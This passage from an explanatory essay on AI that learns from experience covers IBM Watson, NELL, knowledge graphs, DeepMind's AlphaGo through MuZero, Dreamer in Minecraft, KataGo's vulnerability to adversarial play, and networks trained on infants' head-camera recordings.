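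This kind of lookup worked for fewer than 2% of clues. To succeed, it needs a program that recognises the relation in the wording of the clue and a database that contains that relation. Ferrucci and colleagues checked 20,000 questions against the relations in Freebase, a large public database, and found that no small group of relations dominated. Even a program that reliably recognised the most frequent ones could help with only about a quarter of the questions.

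The team also compared two simple systems, one that used only text search and one that used only databases. The text system got more questions right when both had to answer every question. The database system's confidence better predicted whether it was right when it could match the names in the clue to its entries, but its performance fell quickly as it attempted more questions. Watson used both sources because IBM wanted the coverage of text and the reliability of databases.

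### How accuracy rose

IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which four people had developed over six years. It got about 33% of questions right in TREC, a standard evaluation for such systems. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13% of the clues right. The team eventually replaced nearly everything and adopted DeepQA, the architecture behind Watson, in late 2007.

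| System | Share of clues it chose to answer | Share of those it got right | Time per clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, after four weeks | 5% | 47% | Not considered |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | About 70% | 2 hours on one processor |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | About 85% | Usually 5 seconds or less |

The system became faster largely because its work was split among 2,500 processor cores. (Two hours divided by 2,500 is about three seconds.) Improving its accuracy took much more human effort. A core team of about 20 people ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging 2,000 processor hours each, or about 11 million hours in total. No single algorithm accounted for the improvement, and the value of each one changed as the team added others that overlapped with it.

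By 2010 progress on Watson was slowing. Ferrucci and colleagues explain that the remaining problems were either very difficult or so specialised that solving one would help with only a few clues. Integration projects often slow down this way, because developers tend to make the most useful connections first.

### From the quiz show to the hospital

An early experiment suggested that the method would transfer fairly well. In 2008, DeepQA got about 35% of TREC questions right without adaptation. The team spent a few weeks adding components from two older systems and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions. Accuracy rose above 60%, well ahead of the systems that had supplied the components. When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, DeepQA scored 51% before adaptation and 67% after. Work on *Jeopardy!* had presumably also made the system better at TREC questions, raising its score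 before adaptation from 35% to 51%.

But TREC questions, like most *Jeopardy!* clues, have short factual answers. Medicine required much more adaptation. Slides hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, from someone who helped train Watson for medicine, describe three kinds. The team had to collect medical texts, write new components for medical language, and find sample questions with correct answers so that the system could relearn its weights. They used 5,000 questions from a quiz competition for doctors. One asks which gene's mutations cause a certain inherited bowel disease, which is close to a *Jeopardy!* clue in form.

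A patient poses a very different kind of problem. The team had access to electronic records going back more than 15 years, but nobody could search a patient's record for a word such as "rash". Doctors used inconsistent abbreviations and repeatedly pasted in the same test results. They added entries to patients' problem lists but seldom removed any, so the lists often contradicted themselves. Watson also could not represent symptoms that change over time.

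Entering the information by hand was a poor alternative. Mycin, an expert system described in the same slides, used 600 rules and recommended acceptable treatment for serious infections in 69% of cases, better than most specialists. Doctors never used it in practice, largely because entering a patient's details took more than half an hour.

*AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes the procedure for moving Watson to a new field. Experts check the system's answers, because it may find a correct one that isn't in the answer key. Researchers sort the errors into classes and estimate the gain from fixing each. They then invent algorithms for the most promising classes, test the algorithms, and repeat the process. Inventing algorithms was the most expensive part. Ferrucci and Brown expected this cost to fall as the stock of algorithms grew, and considered that trend essential for Watson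 to spread to more fields.

At least one new field, medicine, did need substantial invention. Barborak, Buchanan and colleagues built another system, WatsonPaths, for questions that describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis. It splits the description into pieces of information, asks Watson a smaller question about each, and combines the results in a graph of probabilities. It was significantly more accurate than several simpler methods on practice questions for medical exams, though such questions are much tidier than real patient records.

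According to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School*, IBM narrowed its aim in cancer care to building an expert on a few types of cancer, not a general oncologist, and someone who worked on the medical training called it "nothing close to a plug and play". IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* describes clinicians and engineers assembling the reference data, entering cases and adjusting the algorithms by hand. Kohn (2012), writing for IBM in *Clinical Decision Support*, listed the limits that remained from Watson's quiz show version, including fixed content and the need for a history of questions and answers.

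That last requirement is especially hard to meet in oncology. A quiz show has thousands of old clues, each with one agreed answer, but specialists often disagree about the best treatment for a patient, and nobody finds out what would have happened under a different one. In February 2013, IBM announced Watson's first commercial use, for decisions about lung cancer treatment at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The products didn't live up to the early hopes. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. Commercial projects fail for many reasons, so these outcomes are weaker evidence about the method than the engineers' accounts of the work involved.

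### NELL: categories by hand, contents by learning

Watson's designers chose the sources and wrote most of the connections themselves. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program at Carnegie Mellon University, automated more of that work. It began reading the web in January 2010 and ran around the clock for years, so it is relevant to the fourth claim for experience, that learning must continue. But it read text that people had written, and had almost no senses or actions.

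The team gave NELL a list of categories, such as cities and sports teams, and relations, such as which team plays which sport. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that the first version had 123 categories and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL repeatedly used the examples it had to find more. One component learned from known cities that the X in "mayor of X" is often a city, then used the phrase to find other cities. A second looked for lists and tables that included known members of a category. A third learned from the form of names, and a fourth learned rules for inferring new facts from known ones.

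The confidence that NELL gave to a candidate depended on how many of its learned phrases had picked it out:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - 0.5^{c}$$

Here $c$ is the number of phrases. One phrase gives a confidence of 0.5, three give 0.875 and four give about 0.94. NELL accepted a candidate as a belief if one component gave it a confidence above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with lower confidence. The formula in effect assumes that each phrase is wrong half the time, independently of the others. If several phrases tend to make the same mistake, the confidence will be too high.

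Hand-written constraints, such as a rule that nothing could be both a city and an athlete, caught some of the errors. But this version of NELL never withdrew a belief it had accepted, and it trained on its own beliefs in the next cycle.

After 67 days NELL had 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked 100 from each third of the run and found 90% correct in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. Samples of 100 have a margin of error of up to ten points either way, but the decline is too large to be chance. Mistaken beliefs could lead to more mistakes, and NELL had probably learned the easiest facts first.

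Carnegie Mellon University's NELL classified "internet cookies" as baked goods, which led to more mistakes in that category. The team began spending a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors to correct.

*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes NELL after seven and a half years. It had 117 million candidate beliefs, 3.81 million of them (about 3%) with high confidence. To test whether NELL's reading had improved, the team ran versions from 12 points in its history on web text and judged about 11,000 of the resulting beliefs by hand, leaving out any phrase on which a person had ever corrected NELL. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when correct answers rank nearer the top, rose over the years but stayed below 0.6.

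This is better evidence of continued learning than the size of the store, since a program can accumulate beliefs without getting better at reading. People still supplied 85,088 corrections during the first 802 cycles, or 2.4 a month for each category or relation, and introduced new types of learning task when they thought NELL was ready. NELL could also propose its own relations, such as which foods an animal eats, and 62 of these entered the system after a person had filtered them.

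NELL's accuracy varied greatly by category. It was well above 95% for rivers and parts of the body, but well below 50% for the capital cities of countries, which are already listed in tables. NELL also had no way to detect when a category was complete. It found most countries within a few hundred cycles but kept searching, even after a year without a useful addition. Its entries for emotions got worse as it continued, going from "gladness" and "loneliness" to "incredible lightness".

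Mitchell and colleagues point out that a system like NELL can check whether its beliefs agree with each other and with what it reads, but this agreement doesn't guarantee that they are true. More reading may not fix this, because the sources can share an error. A robot, by contrast, may notice that something has gone wrong when it acts on a false belief.

### Graphs and connectors for language models

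Companies were also building knowledge graphs in the same period. Google introduced its Knowledge Graph in 2012 and used it to show facts about people, places and things alongside its search results. A maintained graph like this works well for facts that people have already organized, such as capital cities, which NELL handled poorly.

Language models have made this kind of connection much cheaper to build. Engineers often give a model access to recent or private documents through *retrieval*, in which a program finds relevant text and adds it to the model's input. In plain text retrieval, the program cuts the documents into passages and selects those most similar to the question. Graph-based retrieval adds several steps before anybody asks anything:

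1. A language model reads every passage and extracts entities and relations, so that "Ford pardoned Nixon" becomes (Ford, pardoned, Nixon).
2. The program merges entities that appear under different names.
3. It groups closely connected entities into clusters, and in some versions the model writes a summary of each cluster.

The program follows links from the entities in a question, or collects the relevant summaries, and the model uses this material to answer. Much of this resembles Watson, but one general model replaces dozens of specialised parsers and extractors, which removes much of the cost IBM faced whenever it entered a new field.

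A graph should help most when the answer depends on facts in separate documents. Suppose someone asks whether a drug company has any ties to the drug regulator. One report mentions that the company bought a small laboratory, and another that the laboratory's founder used to work for the regulator. The second report never mentions the company, so a search for similar passages could easily miss it, but a path through the graph connects the company to the regulator. Cluster summaries suit questions about a whole collection that no single passage can answer, such as what its main themes are.

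A knowledge graph helps much less when a single passage answers the question. Extraction can even do harm, because the triple (Ford, pardoned, Nixon) omits the date, which was needed to identify the pardon in IBM's example clue. IBM's two simple systems show the same trade-off between the coverage of text and the precision of structured facts. It therefore makes sense to keep the original passages and use the graph as another way to find them.

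Building the graph also takes a lot of computation. The language model has to read the whole collection and write out what it finds, while plain retrieval needs only an index. When a document changes, the program must extract its facts again, decide which names refer to existing entities, and update the summaries that depend on them. A mistake in merging can affect many answers. If the program treats two people called John Smith as one, answers about either man can include facts about the other.

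Standard connectors reduce a different kind of work: linking a model to live databases and programs. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such links. Connecting 10 applications to 100 sources could require 1,000 separate links without a standard, but only 110 adapters with one, because each application and each source needs just one adapter. But a connector doesn't determine whether "customer" has the same meaning in two databases, or which database to trust when their records conflict.

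### Does a new source improve the rest of the system?

One objection to integration is that each source or component adds its own competence but does little to improve the others, so the tenth field takes almost as much work as the first. Watson's move to medicine fits this description well. Its skill at quiz questions didn't prepare it for hospital records, and a component that compares the positions of countries on a map is of little use in oncology.

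Some evidence points the other way. Work on *Jeopardy!* seems to have improved DeepQA's score on TREC questions even without adapting the system to them. In NELL, progress on one category helped with others, because a phrase that NELL had confidently classified as a beverage could serve as an example of something that isn't a city. Mitchell and colleagues consider these links the main reason NELL could learn thousands of functions from so few examples. In both cases, though, the benefit was limited to one type of task, finding short facts in text.

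Defenders of integration can reply that many users don't need that. A hospital or a bank wants to get reliable answers, know where they came from, and fix a wrong one quickly. Watson's developers could see how each type of evidence had contributed to an answer. For example, when Watson had to name the country that shares Chile's longest land border, simple search scores favoured Bolivia because a border dispute had often been in the news. Watson correctly chose Argentina, which geography and the more reliable sources favoured. NELL also recorded the source of each belief. A language model working from its weights alone can't provide a comparable record.

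This is a good argument for integration in settings where errors have serious consequences, but it depends on how the system uses its facts. In a table that people maintain, one edit corrects an error completely. NELL trained on its own beliefs, so removing "internet cookies" from the baked goods would not by itself remove the other mistakes that followed from it. A graph extracted by a language model has a similar problem, because somebody has to find and rewrite every summary that repeated the error. Errors are therefore easiest to correct quickly when the system looks up facts afresh for each question and stores few conclusions of its own.

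## Go, chess and Minecraft: taking human knowledge out of the program

Watson and NELL depended on text that people had written. Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built a series of game-playing programs that relied less and less on human knowledge. The last program had no human games to study and no copy of the rules to plan with. The series is the best evidence for the third claim for learning from experience, that general methods can feasibly learn what they need.

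The hardest of the board games was Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround the most territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no program can search every continuation. Chess programmers got around the same problem by writing formulas that score a position from features such as the pieces left and the safety of the king. Researchers had long doubted that anything similar would work in Go, which makes the game a good test of tacit knowledge.

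### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo, the first program in the series, started by imitating people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a network was trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played earlier versions of itself, adjusting its weights to win more often, and eventually beat the original in over 80% of games. Another network learned from self-play to predict the winner. AlphaGo also judged positions by playing them out quickly to the end, using a crude program that recognised small patterns of stones.

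It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind's next three programs each did without something that an earlier one had used:

| Program | Games | Human games studied | Use of the rules in planning | Other built-in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | 30 million positions | Throughout the search | Board as a grid, hand-designed features |
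| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | None | Throughout the search | Board as a grid, its symmetries |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) | None | Throughout the search | Board as a grid, typical number of legal moves |
| MuZero (2019) | The same three, and 57 Atari video games | None | Only the list of legal moves in the current position | Board as a grid, or recent screen images |

### The self-play loop

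Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how AlphaGo Zero could improve without human examples. A single network takes a position $s$ and outputs $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is a probability for each move and $v$ is the predicted result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights are random at first, so both outputs are useless. The program then repeats four steps.

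1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play from the current position. At each point in a line it picks the move $a$ with the highest total of $Q(s,a)$, the average value found for that move so far, and a bonus roughly proportional to $P(s,a)/(1+N(s,a))$. Here $P$ is the network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, so the bonus favours promising moves that the search has neglected. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result goes into the averages for the moves that led there.
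2. **Play.** The search has tried some moves more often than others. These counts give a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program picks its move from them.
3. **Score.** At the end of the game, the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. **Learn.** The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

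The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the next round of games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the opponent has no good reply and uses 60% of its lines to explore that move. Training then moves the network's estimate towards 60%. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts from the better estimate and can use its 1,600 lines to look further ahead.

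This partly answers Turing's worry that rewards carry little information. A whole game yields only one win or loss, but the search also produces a full set of preferred moves at every turn. Much of this extra information comes from the rules, which the program uses to work out the exact board position after each imagined move. A learner without a perfect simulator cannot get that information as easily.

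### How strong the programs became

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver's team also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, had the same network design and training loop as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11.

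Master still had human knowledge built in, and it accounted for 1,119 of the 1,446 points gained in rating, or about three-quarters. Removing that knowledge can explain at most the remaining 327 points. That thousands of years of Go expertise turned out to be unnecessary is still remarkable. But the larger gain came from better algorithms and network design, which fits Brooks's reply to Sutton that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere.

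Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied almost the same method to chess and shogi. Their program, AlphaZero, used the same settings for every game, apart from the amount of random exploration, but trained a separate network for each. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program that relied on hand-designed features, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, 90–8, with two draws.

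AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but its self-play games ran on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, so those four hours amount to more than two years on one chip. The full chess run took nine hours and 44 million games, which would take someone playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

### Learning the rules as well

In an ordinary game program, the search needs the rules to know which position follows from a move, which moves are legal there, and whether the game is over. MuZero replaced all of this with a learned world model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the model into three functions:

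$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far into an internal state $s^0$. Given a state and an imagined action $a^k$, $g$ predicts the reward and the next state. Given a state, $f$ outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does. The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves, so its internal states don't have to resemble a board and can leave out any detail that doesn't affect play.

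MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero. It also did well on Atari games, where no earlier planning program had matched the best methods that learn without a model. One version trained on 200 million frames of each game, about 39 days of continuous play, and reached a median score of 731%, where 100% is a human tester's score. The best earlier program with the same amount of training had reached 431%.

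Planning helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Its Atari scores levelled off at around 100 simulated lines of play per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate than in Go. This is a reason to be cautious about planning with learned models in messier settings. MuZero also still practised in the real game, where ordinary software enforced the rules and kept score.

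### Dreamer and the Minecraft diamond

MuZero uses its world model to look ahead before each move, whereas Dreamer, another line of programs, uses one to practise. The agent plays for a while and stores its observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer. The world model learns from these data to encode each image as a compact state and to predict the next state and reward for any action. The agent then plays out short imagined sequences inside the model and learns which actions lead to reward. When it returns to the game, its new experience corrects the model where the predictions were wrong.

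The third version, DreamerV3, appeared in the preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and in *Nature* in 2025. It handled over 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch. Minecraft generates a new landscape of blocks for each game. To reach a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden tool to mine stone, make a stone tool to mine iron, smelt the iron for a better pickaxe, and dig deep underground. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

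"From scratch" means that Dreamer saw no human play, but its designers did help. They rewarded the agent for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, such as the first log and the first iron pickaxe, and these milestones are roughly the steps needed to get one. They also made blocks quicker to break.

Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of non-stop play at the game's normal speed. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3 solved the task only occasionally, and suggests that it may have lacked long-term memory.

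Unlike its predecessor, the Dreamer 4 agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) learned without playing the game. It learned from 2,500 hours of recordings of hired players, which included their mouse and keyboard actions and labels for events in the game, and it practised only inside a world model built from those recordings. It reached diamonds in a small fraction of its hour-long attempts. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, had needed about 70,000 hours of web video as well as practice in the game.

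The reason for this restriction was robotics, where trying out a half-trained agent can be dangerous and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. But it also put human knowledge back in, because the recordings are other people's experience and show the agent what competent play looks like. DreamerV3 had no examples and needed 58 days of play, or about 1,400 hours, which is less than Dreamer 4's recordings contained. The comparison is unfair to Dreamer 4, though, because it had to craft items through the game's real menus, while DreamerV3 had simplified commands.

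### How blank was the slate?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) objected that a mind can start with built-in algorithms, formats for representing things and knowledge, and that AlphaGo Zero had all three. Its programmers supplied the tree search, a grid-shaped input and convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. They also supplied the rules and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value.

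Marcus compared AlphaGo with an earlier DeepMind program for Atari games, which had no built-in rules or search and so was closer to a blank slate. He suspected that the Atari program would have failed at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo's extra structure explained part of its success. Nobody had published a test of the Atari program on Go, so this step of his argument was a guess.

Later results bear on each item in his list. AlphaZero dropped the symmetries and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. MuZero searched without being given the rules and played no worse. The case for keeping search is much stronger. When AlphaGo Zero's network chose moves without lookahead, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, below that of the program that beat Fan Hui. MuZero kept both search and the convolutional layers.

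Marcus was right that the programs always had something built in. But the parts of his list that lasted are useful in many fields, and the parts specific to Go proved unnecessary. Sutton could accept most of this, since *The Bitter Lesson* treats search as one of the general methods that designers should build in. The games offer no support for Lenat's idea of a large store of facts.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

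Self-play had not covered Go as thoroughly as high ratings suggested. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a leading program that learns mainly by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it did not play Go well by any normal standard.

In the best-known attack, KataGo ends up with a large ring-shaped group of stones. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the group. The attack also worked, with no further training, against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

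The failure probably occurred because self-play only produces the kinds of position that two copies of the same program tend to reach. Good players rarely build such rings, so the network had little training in evaluating them, and the search relied on its evaluations. A human player can notice that a group is running out of space whatever its shape. The network had apparently learned something that matches this principle in ordinary games but fails on rings.

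KataGo's developer tried to defend against the attacks by adding them to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added those games too, but another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A different kind of attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

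The researchers also tried many rounds of attack and retraining, and a transformer network in place of the convolutional one. New attackers beat both, so the weakness doesn't seem to be specific to convolutional networks. The defences did reduce the attackers' win rates to well below 97%, but the retrained programs seem to have learned to recognise particular attacks without learning the general principle that would have stopped all of them.

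### What games make easy

Board games suit this kind of learning well because a program can play millions of them at little expense, the score is exact, and mistakes harm nobody. Formal mathematics has most of the same advantages, since software can check a proof. DeepMind later used a related method for mathematics in AlphaProof. A household robot has none of these advantages, and it could not practise loading a dishwasher 44 million times. Silver has since founded a company to take learning from experience much further.

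So the games support the third claim for closed worlds, where it is easy to practice and to measure success. They hardly test the second claim, that an ordinary sensory stream contains the knowledge needed for general competence, because everything that matters in Go follows from its rules. They don't test the fourth claim either, because DeepMind stopped training each program before its matches and the rules of chess don't change during play.

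AlphaZero's algorithm can learn three games, but a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Marcus adds that a person who knows Go can play on a board of another size, or say whether there are more black stones than white, without learning the game again. A single network that learned an unfamiliar game faster because it had already played others would be stronger evidence for general competence. DreamerV3 learned a separate world model for each kind of task, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* leaves a single model across domains to future research.

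## Infant head cameras: what a network learns from a child's own view

Researchers put a small camera on a young child's head, record what the child sees and hears, train a network on the recordings, and check what the network has learned. This tests much more directly than Go whether ordinary sensory experience contains the knowledge needed for general competence.

When a network is trained on a child's recordings, success is easier to interpret than failure. If the network learns to recognise a ball, the recordings must contain enough information for that. If it doesn't, either the information is missing or the learning method is too weak to extract it, and researchers can seldom tell which from a single experiment.

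### Two collections of recordings

SAYCam follows three children, known as S, A and Y, from the age of 6 months to 32 months. Each wore a camera for about two hours a week. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 472 hours, with 194 from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. If a child of that age is awake for ten hours a day, the recordings cover about 2.5% of S's waking hours over the period.

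BabyView is newer and larger. Its 2025 release has 868 hours of high-resolution video from 34 children, mostly between five months and three years old, along with some from three- to five-year-olds at a preschool. Together, the recordings equal about three months of one child's waking experience. The cameras also contain motion sensors.

Both collections are hard to learn from. The picture shakes and blurs, objects block one another, and the same few rooms appear day after day. Networks trained on such footage usually do much worse than the same networks trained on curated pictures from the internet.

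### Matching words to what the child sees

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* that a network had learned the meanings of words from 61 hours of S's recordings. They trained the network, CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), on video frames without object labels, paired with transcripts of what adults were saying at the time, about 37,500 utterances in all.

Speech rarely identifies a single object in view. When a parent says "look at the ball", the frame may also contain a sofa, a cat and somebody's foot. The next time, the ball may be on the grass. Over many occasions, the word "ball" coincides with a ball more reliably than with anything else. Psychologists call learning from this pattern cross-situational learning.

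CVCL does it with two networks. One converts a frame into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{v}$. The other converts an utterance into a list of the same length, $\mathbf{u}$, by averaging a list for each word. Training takes $N$ frame–utterance pairs at a time and reduces this loss:

$$L_{\text{frame}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j/\tau)}$$

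The product $\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j$ is large when frame $i$ and utterance $j$ have similar lists. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right utterance for frame $i$, out of all $N$. An untrained model would give it a probability of about 1/8 if there were eight pairs. The constant $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probability. A second loss does the same for choosing a frame for each utterance, and training uses the average of the two losses. The list for "ball" gradually becomes similar to the lists for frames that contain balls.

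The test resembles one that psychologists use with infants. The model receives a word and four frames from S's videos, only one of which belongs to the right category, and picks the frame whose list is most similar to the word's. Random guessing would get 25% right. CVCL got 61.6% over 22 common categories, with 100 trials for each. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned images across the web, got only 66.7% on the same test. Some categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous in these frames, so even a very good model would lose points. CVCL did only modestly well on another 64 categories that were unlike its training data.

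Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, checked whether this success depended on one child. Only some of S's videos had transcripts, so they ran speech recognition software on all of SAYCam, which gave them 266,000 utterances. They trained separate networks for each child and tested them on 41 categories that appeared in all three children's recordings. The best networks scored 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A. After watching some of A's videos, Vong and Lake suspected that A's score was lower because the parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view.

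A network trained on videos of S that didn't overlap with the test videos scored 57.1%, against 56.9% for one trained on the overlapping videos, so CVCL had not simply memorised particular scenes. But the toys and rooms were largely the same in both sets. Training on all of S's transcribed recordings, about 3.5 times as much data as CVCL had, raised the score to only 63.2%.

A small sample of a child's experience contains enough to learn a good part of what common nouns refer to. The network had some help that a child doesn't get. It received speech as written words, while a child has to find the words in continuous sound. It also went through the same 61 hours up to 400 times in shuffled order.

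### Finding objects by imagining a push

A child needs to tell objects apart before learning what to call them. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, tested whether a network could learn to do this from BabyView without any labels. Their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) learns from pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. It receives the whole of the first frame, $f_1$, and 10% of the second, $f_2^{\text{masked}}$, and has to fill in the rest:

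$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta}\;\big\langle\,\lVert f_2 - \Psi_\Theta(f_1, f_2^{\text{masked}})\rVert^2\,\big\rangle$$

Here $\Psi_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, and the angle brackets mean an average over the training pairs. The program divides each frame into 1,024 small squares, called patches, and reveals about 102 randomly chosen patches of the second frame.

Those patches are too few to show what anything looks like, so the network has to get that from the first frame. The patches do show where things have moved. If a patch of red sleeve appears slightly further left than before, the rest of the arm has probably moved left too. The network therefore has to learn which parts of a scene move together, and people can use this knowledge to find objects in a still picture:

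1. They choose a patch on, say, a cup, and put it about 30 pixels to the right in an otherwise hidden second frame.
2. They also reveal the corners of the picture in their original places, which signals that the camera hasn't moved.
3. The network fills in the rest. If it has learned that the parts of a cup move together, the whole cup shifts and the table stays put.
4. A short routine marks the pixels that moved. It repeats the process for eight directions and combines the results into an outline of the cup.

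Other routines work similarly. One follows a point from one frame to the next by painting a white dot on it in the first frame and finding where the dot appears in the prediction. Another judges depth by doing the same with pictures from a left and a right camera, because nearer points shift more between the two views. *Zero-shot* means the network never receives an example of any of these tasks.

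The results for the larger version of ZWM, with a billion weights, were as follows.

| Task | After 868 hours of BabyView | After about 7,000 hours of varied video | Best specialised system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following points between two frames | 65% | 74% | 62.5% |
| Saying which of two points is farther away (chance is 50%) | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Outlining objects (overlap with the true outline, from 0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
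| Predicting what a moving hand does to objects | 95% | 100% | None available |

The specialised systems learned from labelled examples of their tasks. One of them followed points about as well as the version of ZWM trained on varied video, at 74.5%, but only when given the whole video instead of two frames.

Aw and colleagues then used only the 132 hours from one child, recorded between 9 and 30 months. The results were similar on most tasks. They also trained the network in a single pass through the video in order of the child's age, shuffling ten-second clips only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. It again did about as well. This is good evidence for the second claim, and also suggests that some kinds of continual learning are easier than the usual warnings about catastrophic forgetting imply.

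The score for predicting what a hand does needs some caution, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture, and the network was given the hand's new position. A prediction could pass by moving the right object in roughly the right direction. ZWM also has no memory beyond two frames, so Aw and colleagues did not test whether it learns that hidden objects continue to exist. This was McCarthy's main example of knowledge a child must have built in, and the results don't show whether it can be learned instead.

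### Word learning in time order

Learning words in time order has proved much harder. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained networks, including their own system, BabyCL, on S's recordings from beginning to end and gave them CVCL's four-choice test.

| Training method | Correct answers (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| CVCL, shuffled data, 400 passes | 57.3% |
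| CVCL, one naive pass in time order | 27.5% |
| CVCL, one pass with extra replay | 36.4% |
| BabyCL, one pass with replay | 43.4% |

The naive version learned almost nothing. The paper's main text describes it as having no replay, but according to the appendix, it trains on one batch of stored data each time new clips arrive, while the version with extra replay trains on six. If the appendix is right, much of the nine-point gain came from training on the same material more often.

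BabyCL also divides the video at scene changes into events of about three minutes, and learns to distinguish frames from different events. It learns from video in which nobody is speaking as well, which the CVCL versions trained in time order don't use. It keeps one replay buffer for video and another for pairs of frames and utterances. In total, BabyCL closed about half of the gap between the naive pass and the shuffled training.

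However, "one pass" applies only to the arrival of new clips. The system returns to old material many times, and each buffer can hold 60% of its stream. When Jiang and colleagues cut the video buffer to 12% of the stream, accuracy fell from 45.0% (the best run at full size) to 38.5%, barely above the simpler replay method's 37.5% in that comparison. A child presumably remembers and revisits some experiences too, but it is hard to believe that a toddler stores most of what they have seen as pictures.

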